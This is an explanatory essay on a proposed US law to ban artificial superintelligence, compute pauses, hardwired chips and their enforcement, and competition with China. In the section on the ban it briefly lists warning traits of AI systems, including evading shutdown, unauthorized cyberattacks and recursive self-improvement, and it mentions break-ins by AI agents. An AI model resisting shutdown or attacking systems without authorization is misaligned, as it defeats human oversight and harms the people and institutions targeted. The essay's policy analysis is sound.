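Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced the House version the next day. The bill covers AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields or that could destroy or disempower humanity, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

The sponsors' wording has varied on whether the ban covers systems that match human performance or only those that exceed it. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* cites a summary that included systems able to "match or exceed" human performance, or easily modified to do so. The sponsors' release, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, uses only "exceeds". Under the first wording, a company could break the law by building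 a system that only matches human performance, and some would argue that today's models already do.

Under the proposed ban, nobody could develop, deploy, own or fund a superintelligence. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI* reports that the ban would also cover systems with warning traits, such as evading shutdown, carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks, helping to design biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or improving themselves recursively.

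A separate pause would apply to models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold the head of the new department would adjust every year. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such models, or deploy any they had not yet released, but people could keep using those already on the market. The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above this threshold by mid-2025, so the pause would reach well beyond the few companies at the frontier. Taken literally, the ban on modification would also stop a developer from retraining a released model to correct a dangerous fault.

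After the pause, companies would need authorization to develop advanced models and approval to deploy them. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, published by Tom's Guide, reports that the department could also order a system modified, disabled or disconnected from the internet. The bill thus adds a ban to the two licences that Anderljung and colleagues considered in 2023, one for development and one for release.

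Decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office compares this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Other employees could lose the right to work in the industry for ten years. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which means forced dissolution and the loss of their charter.

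Prison can deter the managers of a judgment-proof company, because they cannot pass the sentence on to an insurer or to creditors. But punishment comes too late if the company's system can already overthrow the government. The department would therefore have to catch violators while they were still preparing, which is a good reason to ban funding and warning traits as well as the finished system.

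The warning traits also cause the bill's most practical difficulty. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has them. The sponsors cite this summer's break-ins by AI agents as grounds for the bill. Their release partly answers the objection. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a model could survive in altered form. However, developers don't know how to remove a model's hacking ability reliably without making it a worse programmer. The classifiers on Fable 5 only blocked requests and left the ability in place. If the department insisted on removal, companies might have to withdraw their best models.

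Some employees of AI companies support the ban. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes support from a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, but describes the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won both houses, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause at the top of their agenda on "day 1". But Trump could veto the bill, and overriding him takes two thirds of each house. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before models are released. Unless he or many Republicans change their minds, the bill is unlikely to become law before his term ends in January 2029.

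### Chips that only run approved models

An ordinary AI chip loads a model's weights from memory and can change them. Training a model means changing its weights repeatedly. The most direct way to prevent training is to build the finished weights into the chip's circuits, where nobody can rewrite them.

Such chips exist. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes chips from the company Taalas that can each run only one model. They produce about 17,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second for each user, roughly ten times as many as a general-purpose AI chip. Taalas designed them for speed rather than arms control, and its first chip held a small model with 8 billion parameters. A frontier model would have to be spread over many chips, and correcting a fault in it might mean replacing them all.

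Less drastic restrictions would keep the chips flexible. For example, a chip could need a renewable digital licence to run at full speed, or contain a switch that shuts it down. But *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) cites a finding that such enforcement mechanisms are still mostly policy proposals that nobody could build yet. A software lock may also have a flaw that lets the owner open it, a risk avoided by building the weights into the chip's circuits.

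Governments could stop production of new training chips because so few companies can make them. ASML in the Netherlands is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading AI chips, and three companies, two of them South Korean, make nearly all the fast memory the chips need. China is a partial exception because SMIC makes AI chips there with older machines, though in smaller numbers.

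The chips already in data centres are a harder problem, and better algorithms make it worse. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of language model performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 4,400 in three years. If a fifth of the old chips wore out each year, about half would still be working after three years. To offset the better algorithms, governments would also have to remove about 56 percent of the surviving chips every year, which means buying or confiscating hardware that still makes money for its owners.

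One reply is that algorithms would improve more slowly during the pause, since researchers find better methods partly by running large experiments. That is probably true, but nobody knows by how much. A pause that relied on this slowdown would need a chip limit that fell every year.

### Catching a hidden training run

Inspectors could check declared chips by random sampling. If one chip in a hundred were a disguised training chip, a sample of 300 would include at least one about 95 percent of the time. Sampling would not detect a secret data centre, so inspectors would also need sales records and data on electricity use. A site with 100,000 of today's chips draws well over 100 megawatts and is hard to hide, but a site with 4,400 might need about 6 megawatts.

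Until the old chips are gone, inspectors also need to know how people are using them. *The Closing Window* (2026) explains that monitoring should ideally distinguish training from inference (running a finished model) without exposing everything else the owner does. This is difficult because reinforcement learning, a form of training, consists largely of inference, with the model attempting a task many times for each adjustment of its weights.

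If governments do not trust the monitoring, *The Closing Window* suggests that they could demand to see all the work the chips do. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival countries confirm it. This would end the income from running models, making restraint much more expensive. Hardwired chips would reduce this cost, because hospitals and businesses could still use approved models. But those models could produce training data for a secret model, so anyone cheating would need fewer training chips.

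| | Who must agree | How a breach comes to light | What people may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Congress and the president | Embedded evaluators, audits and incident reports | Train and sell models, use older models for research and the new one for safety work |
| Ban | Congress and the president, plus other countries for a worldwide ban | Monitoring and inspection by the new department | Use released models during the pause and approved ones afterwards |
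| Hardwired chips | The countries that make advanced chips or already own many, including China | Inspection of chips and data centres, sales records and electricity use | Run approved models |

### Would China catch up?

Amodei estimates the American lead at roughly six to twelve months. If a 60-day wait stopped all other work, American developers would progress at 60 percent of their present speed. Chinese developers at their current pace would erase a six-month lead in 15 months and a twelve-month lead in two and a half years. If the Americans kept working with older models during the wait, as in the table of waits, the lead would last from nearly three years to five and a half.

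The waiting period is therefore sustainable for some time, but not indefinitely. The estimate may be too pessimistic, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to copy during a pause. Amodei also wants to hold China back with tighter controls on chip exports and limits on its use of data centres abroad. In thezvi's view, the American lead is large enough that worry about China should not decide the matter.

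A ban or a chip replacement would eventually need China's consent, since either would stop American progress for a while. The Sanders and Casar bill directs the government to seek international agreements, but also to use export controls. These two policies may conflict, because China has little reason to give up its training chips while the United States is trying to keep it from having any, unless it expects the same limits to bind the Americans. But the United States could also offer to ease the export controls in return.

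Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian countries might build powerful AI first. He also cites AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely. The first reason would disappear if all the relevant countries paused together, so thezvi wants him to say whether he would then support a pause. If he would not, his disagreement with Casar is about the technology itself, and a treaty with China would not settle it.

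### Who decides, and what people would lose

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam makes a similar complaint about the November essay. He argues that companies with large legal teams get to write the rules meant to govern them, and that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who could shut a model down. Amodei can answer the first point by noting that his rules would exempt smaller companies and slow Anthropic itself, but he has less of an answer to the second.

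This concern applies even more to the ban. Blaze Media's *Bern notice* warns that a cabinet department would politicize decisions about AI. The bill gives the department a board of scientific advisers, but the president would appoint the department's secretary.

Officials would have fewer decisions to make once hardwired chips were in place. But the first decision, which model to approve, would be worth a lot of money to the model's developer, because customers would be tied to it for as long as the chips lasted. Companies would lobby hard for approval. The regulator could approve several models, but it would then have more varieties of chip to inspect.

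All three designs would also delay benefits. Amodei feels this personally because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. People could still use existing models, so they would lose only what better models would have added. That loss is smallest under the waiting period, which lets companies sell a new model while it waits. Under the ban, the loss depends on whether the department approves useful models below the level of superintelligence. Casar would accept the loss under the ban. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes his reply to Amodei that the law must ban "AI too powerful for humans to control."

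### Care, rivals and the length of a pause

A waiting period alone gives developers little reason to be careful. Whoever finishes a model first also finishes waiting first, so a developer still gains by being fast. Amodei's capability thresholds would do more, because a developer could move past a threshold only by improving safety. Anthropic's 2023 pledge was meant to create the same incentive, but the company could rewrite the pledge when it became inconvenient, which it could not do with a law.

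An enforced ban would take away the largest prize companies are competing for. In Gan's model, removing the contest for the prize made a catastrophe much less likely. Companies would still compete to sell the best legal model, and would be tempted to come as close to the limit as they could. Hardwired chips would take away the means to train frontier models without reducing companies' ambition to build them.

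Either American law would bind every frontier developer in the country, which Anthropic's voluntary steps cannot do. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. Google, by contrast, has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, and one of its managers said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

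The length of the bill's pause would depend on the administration. A president who opposed the pause and disliked the department could leave the department understaffed, which would prolong the pause, or appoint a secretary who quickly wrote weak rules to end it. Another pause, the 2025 suspension of gain-of-function research, has run far beyond its planned length.

A pause built into hardware would be slower to undo. A government that left the agreement would need several months to manufacture its first batch of training chips, and longer to fill data centres with them. Other governments could use that time to respond, unless the country had secretly kept enough of its old chips.
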